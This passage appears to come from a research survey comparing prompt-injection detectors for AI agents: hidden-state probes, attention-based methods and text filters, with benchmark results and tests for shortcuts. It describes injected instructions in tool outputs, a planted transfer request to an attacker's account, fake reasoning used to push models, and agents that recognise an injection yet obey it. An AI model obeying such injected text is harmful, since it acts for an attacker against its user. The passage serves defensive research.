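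The PIShield paper argues that comparing the user's request with the text being checked fails when the two are closely related. An injection may ask for a wrong answer to the question the user asked, which hardly changes the task. PIShield can still detect it because the text contains an instruction. But ordinary emails contain instructions too, and PIShield, like an input filter that receives only the email, can't check them against the user's request.

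*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstructDetector, which also reads only the external text. It combines the last token's hidden state with *gradients*, which measure how small changes to a model's weights would affect its output. To get the gradients, InstructDetector pairs the text with the reply "Sure," a typical response to an instruction, and calculates how the weights in an attention layer would have to change to make that reply more likely. These changes are presumably different for a text that contains an instruction than for a news article. A small neural network, trained on just 200 texts, classifies the combined features.

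The gradients add little accuracy, and computing them requires a backward pass through the model as well as the usual forward pass. On the test texts that differed most from the training data, accuracy was 96.2% with hidden states alone and 96.9% with hidden states and gradients.

### Whose words does the model take them to be?

Ye and colleagues tested role tags with a classifier called a *role probe*. It has a set of weights for each of five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and tool output) and gives each token a probability for each role. Training the probe requires no examples of attacks, and 1,250 sequences of web text were enough for each model.

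Detectors that read a model's internals often classify injected text as the role it imitates. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages under tool tags, as if they had arrived in a web page. Across four models, the average estimated probability that these messages came from a user was still between 76% and 88%, while the estimated probability that they were tool output never exceeded 20%.

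Another experiment adds to the evidence that this confusion helps attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues planted fake reasoning in harmful requests, and the probes gave it an average probability of 79% of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. When they rewrote the fakes to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the probability dropped to 29%, and the attack success rate per attempt fell from 61% to 10%.

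A detector could compare the role in the tag with the role the probe assigns, and flag tool output that looks like a user's message. Ye and colleagues leave this question open. Their results suggest that the comparison would produce many false alarms, because the messages they moved under tool tags weren't injections, and an ordinary email from a colleague could sound as much like a user.

### What a defender needs

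All these methods need access to some model's internals. The owner of a closed model has this access, and Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic already runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can also read its internals. A developer who rents a closed model through an API usually receives only text, so they need to run the same input through a second model whose internals they can read.

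PIShield and InstructDetector can run on a model other than the agent's because they need only the external text. Wen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to screen texts for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Probes on agents may also work on a separate model. When Dong and colleagues replayed other models' runs through Qwen3-8B, a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as probes on the models that had produced the runs. But these detectors measure how the stand-in model reacts to the text, and the agent may react differently.

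| Method | What it reads | Processing beyond the agent's own | Examples for training or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent probe | State just before the model's turn | None | Agent runs with known injections |
| TaskTracker | Change in state after external text | Two forward passes with the added prompt | Texts with and without harmless inserted tasks |
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the user's request | None | 30 sentences, with and without a simple injection |
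| PIShield | State after the external text alone | One forward pass | 20,000 labeled texts |
| InstructDetector | State and gradients for the external text alone | One forward and one backward pass | 200 labeled texts |
| Role probe | State of each token | None | Ordinary text under different role tags |

TaskTracker may not need its extra passes. On Mistral 7B, its linear probe worked just as well without the added prompt, and leaving it out lets the probe use states that the model computes anyway.

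### Exposure and obedience

*Exposure* means the model has read an injection, and *obedience* means it follows the injection. Most of these detectors learn from exposure labels, which are easy to get because the researchers planted the injections. Obedience labels require running the model and judging what it did, and they may not apply to another model.

TaskTracker's developers consider it an advantage to detect exposure to an injected task, because predicting whether the attack will succeed is harder. The distances were about the same whether the model carried out the injected task, refused it or never mentioned it. But the deltas also depend on how the model is told to treat the text. When Mixtral 8x7B summarized old chat logs full of requests, Abdelnabi and colleagues told it more and more firmly to ignore those requests, and the average distance fell from 1.15 to 0.54, about the level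 of ordinary clean text. They say they don't know what the deltas capture.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared detectors separately on attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. They used adapted versions of four methods described above and of the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic technique that translates hidden states into words the model may be about to use. On each of two open models, every detector had to separate 2,000 attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs. An attack succeeded if the model's reply followed the injected instruction. The AUROCs were:

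| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Agent probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield did best on attacks that the model had resisted anyway. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a detector to recognize and for the model to reject. Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks, which makes sense if a model has to draw on the attacker's instruction to follow it.

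However, Gupta and Tembey had strengthened some failed attacks with extra text until they worked, and these made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma 4. A detector might have reacted to the extra text rather than to the difference in outcome. This is less likely for Qwen3.6, where the pattern was the same but only 53 of the 800 successes had been strengthened this way. PIShield also received the user's request along with the external text, which it wasn't designed for, so its scores may not reflect how the original would perform.

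The agent probe's results show that the training label alone doesn't determine what a detector responds to. Dong and colleagues trained their probe on exposure, as Zou and colleagues did with PIShield, but in this test the probe was better at identifying successful attacks.

Developers can also train a probe directly on whether the model obeys an injection. BASIS, another internals-based detector cited by Gupta and Tembey, trained separate probes for exposure and obedience. The exposure probe separated attacks from clean inputs perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.71. The probe trained on the outcome reached 0.95. Dong and colleagues had less success with Qwen3-8B, where probes reached 0.96 to 0.98 for exposure and 0.83 to 0.89 for the outcome. An agent's run can continue for several turns after it reads an injection, which probably makes the outcome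 harder to predict from a single hidden state.

A model can represent an injection internally and still follow it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 moments at which their probe had correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3-8B. They used another language model to classify what the agent wrote and did next. In 47% of cases, the agent's reasoning mentioned the risk, but its next step wasn't a successful defense. In another 31%, it never discussed the risk. In the remaining 22%, it decided to resist and acted safely.

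Their remedy is to start the model's reasoning, whenever the probe's score passes 0.5, with a short statement that the tool output may contain someone else's task and that the model must keep to the user's. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate per attempt on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the statement at every turn gave similar protection, but the agent then completed only 54% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 69% when the statement was added only after the probe's score passed the threshold. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the model correctly wrote that it should ignore the injected task and then made the attacker's tool call anyway.

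## Tests on attacks the detector has not seen

An attacker's next injection will differ from the ones a detector trained on. To find out how much that matters, researchers test the detector on data they left out of training. They may leave out only certain attack wordings, or a whole dataset with its own kinds of documents, tasks and harmless examples. Detectors tend to do worse as more of these differ from the training data at once.

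### New attacks in similar passages

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained TaskTracker, the detector based on activation deltas, only on harmless inserted tasks. They then tested it on passages containing malicious requests, programming tasks and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and introduced these with phrases modeled on known injections. Some test passages were longer than the training passages, and some users asked for two things at once. On six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the linear probe on the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.994 to 0.999.

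Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, objects that TaskTracker's developers held out types of attack but trained and tested within the same datasets. This is only partly right, because although some test passages came from another part of the training dataset, the rest came from a new one, as did all the inserted tasks. But the training and test examples were made the same way, by software that pasted a task into a passage someone wrote to answer questions, and an agent's tool outputs look quite different from that.

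Within that recipe, the probe seems to detect more than a sudden change of subject. On the smallest model, it scored 0.999 at its best layers when the injected question was about the same passage as the user's question. Abdelnabi and colleagues also made harder clean texts that worded the same questions as ordinary prose, such as "you may be wondering". A probe on a late layer still separated these from real injections with an AUROC of 0.997, but a probe on an early layer reached only 0.577.

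They also compared TaskTracker with two text filters, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard. The second test in the table used about 13,000 private examples, including long documents, encoded text, tool use and very subtle injections.

| Detector | AUROC, main test | AUROC, harder private test |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained for the private test | – | 0.989 |
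| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

Prompt Shields was trained on data similar to the private test, and it beat TaskTracker on that test until TaskTracker was also trained on such data. So the training data mattered at least as much as whether the detector used text or hidden states. Prompt Guard did much worse on the private test, but Meta has since replaced that detector.

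### New agent settings

Dong and colleagues ran a similar test on agents. Each of their settings in AgentDojo combined a task suite, an attack template and one of four versions of the system prompt. There were 92 valid combinations. They trained the probes on eight of these, which combined the office and Slack suites with two attacks and two system prompts. Their strictest test used only the 16 settings in which all three parts were new. These combined the banking and travel suites with four other attacks and the other two system prompts.

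Across eight open models, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on these 16 settings. Probes that used random directions instead of trained weights averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Model size made no obvious difference. Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, had the highest score, and Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion, got 0.977 (an appendix gives 0.960). Varied training data made little difference on GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters), where a probe trained on a single setting reached 0.944, compared with 0.949 for one trained on all eight.

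One reason to discount these figures somewhat is that two of the four held-out templates shared most of their text with a template used in training. One was the same message without its opening lines, and the other added a list of tool calls. Only the remaining two templates were a real test of new wording.

The other reason is that Dong and colleagues picked the best layer for each model using the results of the strict test itself. They disclose this, and it hardly matters for Qwen3-8B. In an experiment on where to read the hidden state, its layers averaged 0.948 and the best scored 0.976. For Qwen3.5-9B, however, the average was 0.718 and the best was 0.926. Training scores would have helped little in finding the good layers, because they averaged 0.982 across all layers.

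A test on other benchmarks avoids the first problem. Dong and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B probe only on AgentDojo, then tested it on 15,147 moments from InjecAgent and AgentDyn, two benchmarks with different tasks and tools. It reached an AUROC of 0.965. This figure pools the two benchmarks, and about 70% of the moments came from AgentDyn, so it doesn't show how well the probe did on InjecAgent alone.

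The signal also carries over between languages. Dong and colleagues translated AgentDojo into Chinese and trained probes on Qwen3-8B in one language or both:

| Training language | AUROC on English | AUROC on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The translation kept the structure of every task and injection, so little changed except the language. Abdelnabi and colleagues instead kept the request and the passage in English and put only the injection in another language. On Mixtral 8x7B, TaskTracker's average distance was 1.20 for these injections, compared with 1.35 for similar English ones and 0.55 for clean text.

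The Qwen3-8B probe's good results on other models' runs, described earlier, came from the 16 strict settings. The probe was therefore tested on new settings and another model's writing at the same time.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin's test was harder. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts included indirect injections, jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless texts were mostly emails and chat prompts.

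He first scored linear probes by ordinary cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the pooled texts and testing on the remaining fifth, so that every dataset appeared on both sides. He then left out one dataset at a time, trained on all the others, and tested on the missing one. (He merged two very similar datasets, so there were 17 rounds.)

| Model | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, datasets left out |
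|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so in the ordinary test a probe could do well just by recognizing which dataset a text came from. Fomin tried seven standard remedies for such shortcuts, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions in the hidden states that best identified a dataset. None raised accuracy on the datasets left out of training by more than 0.7 percentage points.

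Results also vary widely between kinds of attack, so an average is a poor predictor of the result for any one of them. With the default threshold, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks when that dataset was left out of training. It caught only 71.4% of the malicious emails from LLMail-Inject, a hacking competition, and wrongly flagged 17.4% of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. Its accuracy on BIPIA, a benchmark with injections in emails, tables and code, was 63.1%.

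The probe on Qwen3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, while a probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% or 64.8% of them, depending on the layer. The makeup of the datasets probably explains these results. Every InjecAgent example was an attack inside a tool output, and the all-harmless datasets contained no agent runs. A probe could therefore score close to 100% by flagging everything in the unfamiliar format, or 0% by treating it as safe, without recognizing any injections.

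This may also explain why Fomin's results look much worse than Dong and colleagues'. Both studied Qwen3.5-2B, and Dong and colleagues' probe reached 0.979 in their strict test. But they had trained it on thousands of tool outputs, with and without injections, and the strict test contained more of the same kind. Fomin trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* reports even weaker transfer. The study trained each detector on one of four datasets and tested it on the other three. A classifier on the last layer's hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.58 across five models and all 12 pairings, barely better than guessing. When trained on AgentDojo, it scored 0.91 on held-out AgentDojo cases and 0.54 to 0.56 on the other three datasets. These figures are less reliable than Fomin's because the AgentDojo data had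 only 51 examples, InjecAgent had only 16 harmless ones, and the classifier read only the last layer, which may not have been the best one.

Attention Tracker averaged 0.75 in the same test. Its developers had claimed that heads chosen with a few generated sentences would work on any dataset. With heads chosen that way, it scored 0.97 on short, single-turn prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo. It does work well for some narrow applications. *PVDetector* (2026) attacked a trip-planning agent with off-topic requests. Attention Tracker missed less than 2% of each type of attack, while the text filter Prompt Guard 2 missed over 90% of one type.

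Attention Tracker relies on attacks drawing attention away from the user's request, and its trouble on AgentDojo seems to be that this doesn't always happen. On Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads attended more to the user's request during AgentDojo attacks, and Attention Tracker discards such heads. AttnDA, the version with a trained classifier, can use them. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on that dataset, but no more than 0.65 after training on another.

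### Text filters under the same test

Text filters have the same weakness. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares 15 of them on BIPIA and on simulated agents from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. Software replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, to get tool outputs that were certain to be clean. It then repeated the calls with injections in place and marked every output that changed.

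The table gives the share of attacks caught with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. The last row gives results for a general-purpose model whose input also included the user's request.

| Filter | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
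| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A filter's rank on BIPIA had essentially no relation to its rank on AgentDojo. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and 13th on AgentDojo. Its published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains the difference. None of those inputs contained attack strings from the BIPIA test, but the training and test attacks came from the same benchmark and appeared in the same kinds of documents, so the test was held out only in a weak sense.

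Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. The τ-bench test placed all 62 in product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it had never seen.

Horizon-Labs, by contrast, did best on both agent benchmarks. Five of its training datasets contain agent-style injections, with instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. A search of those datasets for exact copies found no attack text from any of the benchmarks, but it could have missed paraphrases, so the lead isn't conclusive evidence that Horizon-Labs detects unseen attacks. Still, both cases suggest that a filter needs training inputs in the format it will screen.

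False alarms were more predictable, since filters that flagged many clean outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged at least one clean output in 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks, so an agent that stopped at every alarm would have failed most tasks with no attacker present. Horizon-Labs flagged no clean outputs on AgentDojo. High false-alarm rates didn't show up in tests on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of business emails but 30% of AgentDojo's clean outputs.

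Simpler filters can fail completely on new text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. It scored perfectly on the synthetic examples released with it, but in a set of 50 newly generated business documents, it caught none of the 30 that contained paraphrased injections. The paper's pattern-matching rules did better on three outside benchmarks, catching 55% to 85% of attacks. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections.

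### Comparing the two families directly

Fomin compared his probe with several text-based defenses on the same attacks. With a strict threshold, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 53.1% of indirect injections and flagged 3.7% of harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of the injections but flagged only 0.4% of harmless texts, so we can't tell from these results alone which defense is better. Fomin reports that the probe also outperformed the others when he matched the false-alarm rates.

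The comparison with a language-model judge is easier to interpret. With three worked examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B as the judge caught 46.0% of indirect injections with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. The probe on the same model caught 68.2% with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. However, the judge's results depended heavily on its prompt. With other prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of injections, and with the prompt that reached 93%, it also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts.

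These results favor internals-based detectors, but the comparison wasn't quite equal. Fomin trained his probe on the rest of his collection but used the filters as released. A filter trained on the same collection might have narrowed the gap. The closest to an equal comparison is TaskTracker's private test, where TaskTracker scored 0.989 and Prompt Shields scored 0.959 after both had been trained on similar data. Because of that training, however, the test didn't measure how well either detector handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

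A detector's training data looks more important than whether it is black-box or internals-based. Horizon-Labs and the probes from Dong and colleagues both did well on agents after training on agent-style inputs. PIGuard and Fomin's probes had much less of that training and gave erratic results on agents.

### The knowledge–action gap

Dong and colleagues call the difference between registering an injection and resisting it the *knowledge–action gap*. Comparing models makes the gap easy to see. The probe on Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.976 in the strict test, and attacks succeeded in 24.1% of all the runs in which the model encountered an injection. The probe on GLM-5.2 had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.949, but attacks on that model succeeded only 0.4% of the time.

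Models seem to have the information needed to detect injections before developers train them to follow instructions. Dong and colleagues replayed the agent runs through the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which had learned only to predict text. New probes on these versions scored 0.964 and 0.945 in the strict test. Later training may therefore need to teach models to act on this information more than to recognize injections.

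It isn't clear what the more resistant models do differently. Dong and colleagues asked each model to choose between pairs of statements about its situation and checked which answers best tracked the probe's score. For Qwen3-8B, the statement that tracked it best was that a tool output contained a directive. For the three models with the lowest attack success rates, it was that injected instructions might be influencing the model's own next response. This fits the idea that these models connect the injection to what they are about to do, but the evidence is a correlation across only eight models.

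Dong and colleagues' probe-triggered warning, described earlier, is meant to make that connection from outside. Once triggered, it stays on for the next three turns. They tested it on six models in the eight hardest banking and travel settings, with 3,408 attack runs for each model and method. They had not trained the probes on either suite. They compared the warning with no defense and with a black-box alternative that adds a safety reminder to every tool output. The last three columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

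| Model | Attack success per attempt: no defense | Reminder | Probe-triggered warning | Tasks completed: no defense | Reminder | Probe-triggered warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 68.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
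| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The fall from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B is large, but the reminder did almost as well and needs no access to the model's internals. On Gemma-4-31B, the two were equally effective. The probe-triggered warning had a clear advantage on the models that were worse at following the reminder, especially Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each task-completion figure is based on only 291 attack-free runs, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

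As on Qwen3-8B, adding the warning at every turn protected Qwen3.5-27B just as well but lowered the share of tasks completed, to 82.4%. The probe helped mainly by avoiding unnecessary warnings.

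## Controlled tests of what the detectors have learned

A held-out test changes the attack, the task or the dataset, but it can't reveal that a detector relies on a cue that separates attacks from harmless cases in both the training and test data. For example, if injections always arrived in the third message, a detector could score well by recognizing third messages. Researchers look for such shortcuts with controlled tests, which keep a case the same except for the injection, or replace the injection with harmless text that resembles it.

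### A web agent and a banner of gibberish

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied an agent that reads web pages as screenshots. They replayed 80 recorded browsing tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that processes images and text. They planted an injection in one step of each task, either as a banner on the screenshot, text in the page's underlying structure, or text in a tool output. For each kind of injection, they trained a separate linear probe on 48 tasks and tested it on 20 others.

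The banner probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. The probes for the two kinds of text injection reached only 0.705 and 0.771.

To find out what the banner probe had picked up, Li, Fan and Zhuang drew three kinds of harmless banner on the same screenshots, in the same place and color:

| Harmless banner | AUROC, this banner against clean screenshots | AUROC, real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
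| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

A detector of malicious instructions should score near 0.5 in the middle column and near 1.0 in the last. This probe couldn't tell an attack from gibberish. It scored real attacks well above boxes without text, so it wasn't just reacting to a colored box. The attack scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, so the probe may register some of the meaning. But the gibberish kept the attacks' mix of capitals and punctuation, and the harmless instructions didn't, so the probe may have been responding to typography. Li, Fan and Zhuang reject the claim that the probe ignores content, partly because they used only five harmless instructions.

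Before training any probes, the researchers had planned a looser control using everyday banners such as cookie notices. The probe passed it, with an AUROC of 0.537 against clean screenshots, but that result alone would have been falsely reassuring because those banners differed from the attacks in color and length as well as in content. The researchers added the matched banners only after seeing the 0.998, so the results are exploratory. They are also imprecise because there were 20 test tasks, and the 95% interval around 0.489 runs from 0.33 to 0.65.

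For the text injections, they trained a classifier on four numbers: the step, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. It scored a perfect 1.000. This is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems, because the last number is zero in every clean case and positive in every attack, and no deployed system would have the clean version to compare with. A stronger reason for doubt is that the text probes tended to rank harmless additions of about the same length above the injections, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

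### Do larger training sets solve the problem?

Dong and colleagues respond that 80 tasks is a small dataset. They reason that a probe relying on quirks of its training data will score higher on that data than on their strict test of new settings, so the gap between the two scores should indicate how much the probe relies on shortcuts. On Qwen3-8B, the training score rose quickly with a few examples while the strict score lagged. With 256 examples, the strict score reached 0.909, and the gap continued to narrow as they added more.

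This is a good answer to the worry that a probe has memorized a small dataset, but not to the main objection, which is that the probe may rely on cues shared by the training and test data. The banner probe scored 0.998 on tasks it had never seen, so its gap could be at most 0.002. It would look almost free of shortcuts by Dong and colleagues' measure, even though it couldn't distinguish attacks from gibberish.

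Their strict test shares such cues with the training data. AgentDojo always delivers an injection inside a tool output, when the agent opens the poisoned item, and the injection usually makes that output longer. Their score of 0.965 on two other benchmarks is stronger evidence because the tasks and tools were different, but injections probably lengthen tool outputs in those benchmarks too.

Fomin looked for shortcuts inside the probe itself. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, each ideally with one meaning. After training a probe on these features, he compared each feature's weight *w* with its weight when he left out one dataset:

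retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (*w* without that dataset) / *w*

If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 in the full probe to 0.1 in a probe trained without the Enron emails, its retention is at most 0.125, so most of its weight depended on those emails. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. A separate classifier correctly identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time. The texts were mostly prompts and documents rather than agent runs, so these percentages may not apply to probes on agents.

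*False Sense of Security* (2025) had already reported a similar problem in probes for harmful requests. One probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 27.5% when the test controlled for patterns of phrasing and trigger words.

### Seven numbers and no model

Kale and Vishwanath ran controlled tests on text-based agents. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs from each of six open models, including runs with no attack. They trained what they call the standard probe, following Dong and colleagues' recipe. Its harmless training examples come from other moments in attacked runs.

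These examples differ from the attacks in more than the injection. When the user has just made a request, for instance, the agent hasn't received any tool output, so no injection can be present. To measure how much such differences give away, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers:

- the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output
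- three measures of length: the whole prompt, the newest tool output, and every tool output so far added together

The classifier used neither the wording of the conversation nor anything from the model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes reached 0.97 to 1.00. On their own, the four numbers about position gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86.

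It would be a poor detector in practice. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, it flagged 6% to 15% of them in familiar applications and caught between 22% and 78% of successful attacks, depending on the model. The high AUROC mainly shows that the standard test is easy. It doesn't prove that the probes rely on position and length, because they could have reached the same score by detecting injections. Testing whether they do rely on position and length requires cases where those features don't indicate whether an output contains an injection.

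### One attack and its harmless counterparts

One of Kale and Vishwanath's examples comes from AgentDojo's banking application. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the agent opens the file. In the attacked run, the bill contains a formatted block with a request for a transfer to the attacker's account, addressed to the model and signed with the user's name. Kale and Vishwanath changed only this block and kept the rest of the conversation.

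The last two columns give the median share flagged across the six models in familiar applications, at the default threshold of 0.5. The figures for real attacks include only attacks the agent obeyed.

| Case | What the bill contains | Should it be flagged? | Standard probe | Probe with matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The formatted block with the attacker's request | Yes | 100% | 99% |
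| Plain-text attack | The attacker's request without the block | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twin | The ordinary bill: a car rental, a total and how to pay | No | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | The same block, with a notice that a meeting has moved | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction | A request that someone bring a laptop to a workshop | No | 90% | 33% |

The clean twin has no suspicious text, so the standard probe's alarms there must come largely from the point reached in the conversation. To confirm that the comparison was fair, Kale and Vishwanath replayed clean runs on four of the models with the injections put back in. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the resulting prompt matched the attacked prompt token for token.

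Look-alikes share the attack's formatting and position, and the standard probe flagged nearly all of them. It also flagged most plain instructions meant for a human reader. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that, on Qwen3-8B, the probe's score most closely tracked whether a tool output contained a directive. In an ordinary inbox, such a monitor would flag many harmless requests between colleagues.

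The standard probe detects part of the injection. It ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven numbers.

### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath's remedy is to train on *matched negatives*, harmless examples that share with the attacks whatever the probe should ignore. For each attack that used the formatted block, they added its clean twin and a look-alike. They also added all the moments from clean runs, and the attacker's request as plain text, so that the block alone would no longer predict the label. These additions enlarged the training data by roughly a tenth. They trained no probe on the harmless instructions, and the look-alikes in the test data used different sentences from those in the training data.

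They also changed the classifier to a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Without any new data, this lowered the share of clean twins flagged from 80% to 59%. Adding the matched negatives reduced that share to 17% and cut the share of look-alikes flagged from 95% to 11%.

They then tried the additions one at a time, with these median results in familiar applications:

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
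|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

The second and third rows have the same number of added examples, so clean data is much more useful when it comes from the points where attacks occur. A developer needs both clean twins and look-alikes, because the twins do little about formatting and training on look-alikes still leaves many false alarms on the twins.

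The benefit of training on harmless look-alikes carried over only partly to other attack templates. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two templates for which the probe's training had included no look-alikes, it flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. That is better than the 92% without any look-alikes in training, but far worse than the 11% for the template it had trained on. They suggest adding look-alikes in every template, which an operator can do only for templates they know about.

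Detection may also be artificially easy in familiar applications because AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each application. In banking, for example, a probe could learn to recognize the attacker's single bank account number.

### Weaker results in new applications

To test the probes in new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained them on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested them on the other two, for all six possible training pairs. False alarms stayed low, at 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, compared with 70% and 94% for the standard probe. But the new probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, down from 95%.

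Much of this change comes from lower scores overall. The median AUROC for attacks against clean twins was 0.92, barely above the standard probe's 0.90, so the new probe wasn't much better at telling them apart. The median hides large differences between models. The next table gives the share of attacks caught when the threshold flags 5% of clean twins:

| Model | Familiar applications: standard probe | Familiar: matched negatives | New applications: standard probe | New: matched negatives |
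|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 98% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7% | 96% | 23% | 31% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 36% | 80% | 59% | 54% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 50% | 95% | 62% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 97% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 88% | 30% | 82% |

Matched negatives helped every model in familiar applications, but in new applications they gave a large improvement for only two models. Training on a third application made little difference. The choice of layer may explain part of the poor result for Qwen3.5-9B. Kale and Vishwanath favored layers near the middle of each model, but the best layers in Qwen3.5-9B are early, as Dong and colleagues also found.

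On Qwen3.5-9B, most of the attacks that the probe missed wouldn't have worked. The agent obeyed 8% of them, compared with 49% of the attacks that the probe caught. On gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B, the agent obeyed missed and caught attacks about equally often.

When an application has just gone live, its operator has no labeled attacks and clean twins for setting a threshold. Kale and Vishwanath therefore tried two realistic alternatives that need no attack examples from the new application. A *carried-over threshold* is set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training, and a *local threshold* is set to flag 1% in the application where the detector will run.

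With the carried-over threshold in new applications, the probe with matched negatives caught a median 82% of successful attacks and the standard probe caught 80%. With the local threshold, the standard probe caught 87% and the probe with matched negatives caught 74%. Most clean twins score below a threshold this strict, so most of the effect of the standard probe's shortcut doesn't show, while successful attacks tend to score above the threshold.

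AgentDojo's normal traffic contains few harmless texts that look like attacks, so matched negatives could still be useful elsewhere. When the threshold was carried over to new applications, the standard probe flagged 52% of these look-alikes, while the probe trained with matched negatives flagged 12%. The value of matched negatives depends on how many look-alikes an agent receives.

### Shortcuts in black-box defenses

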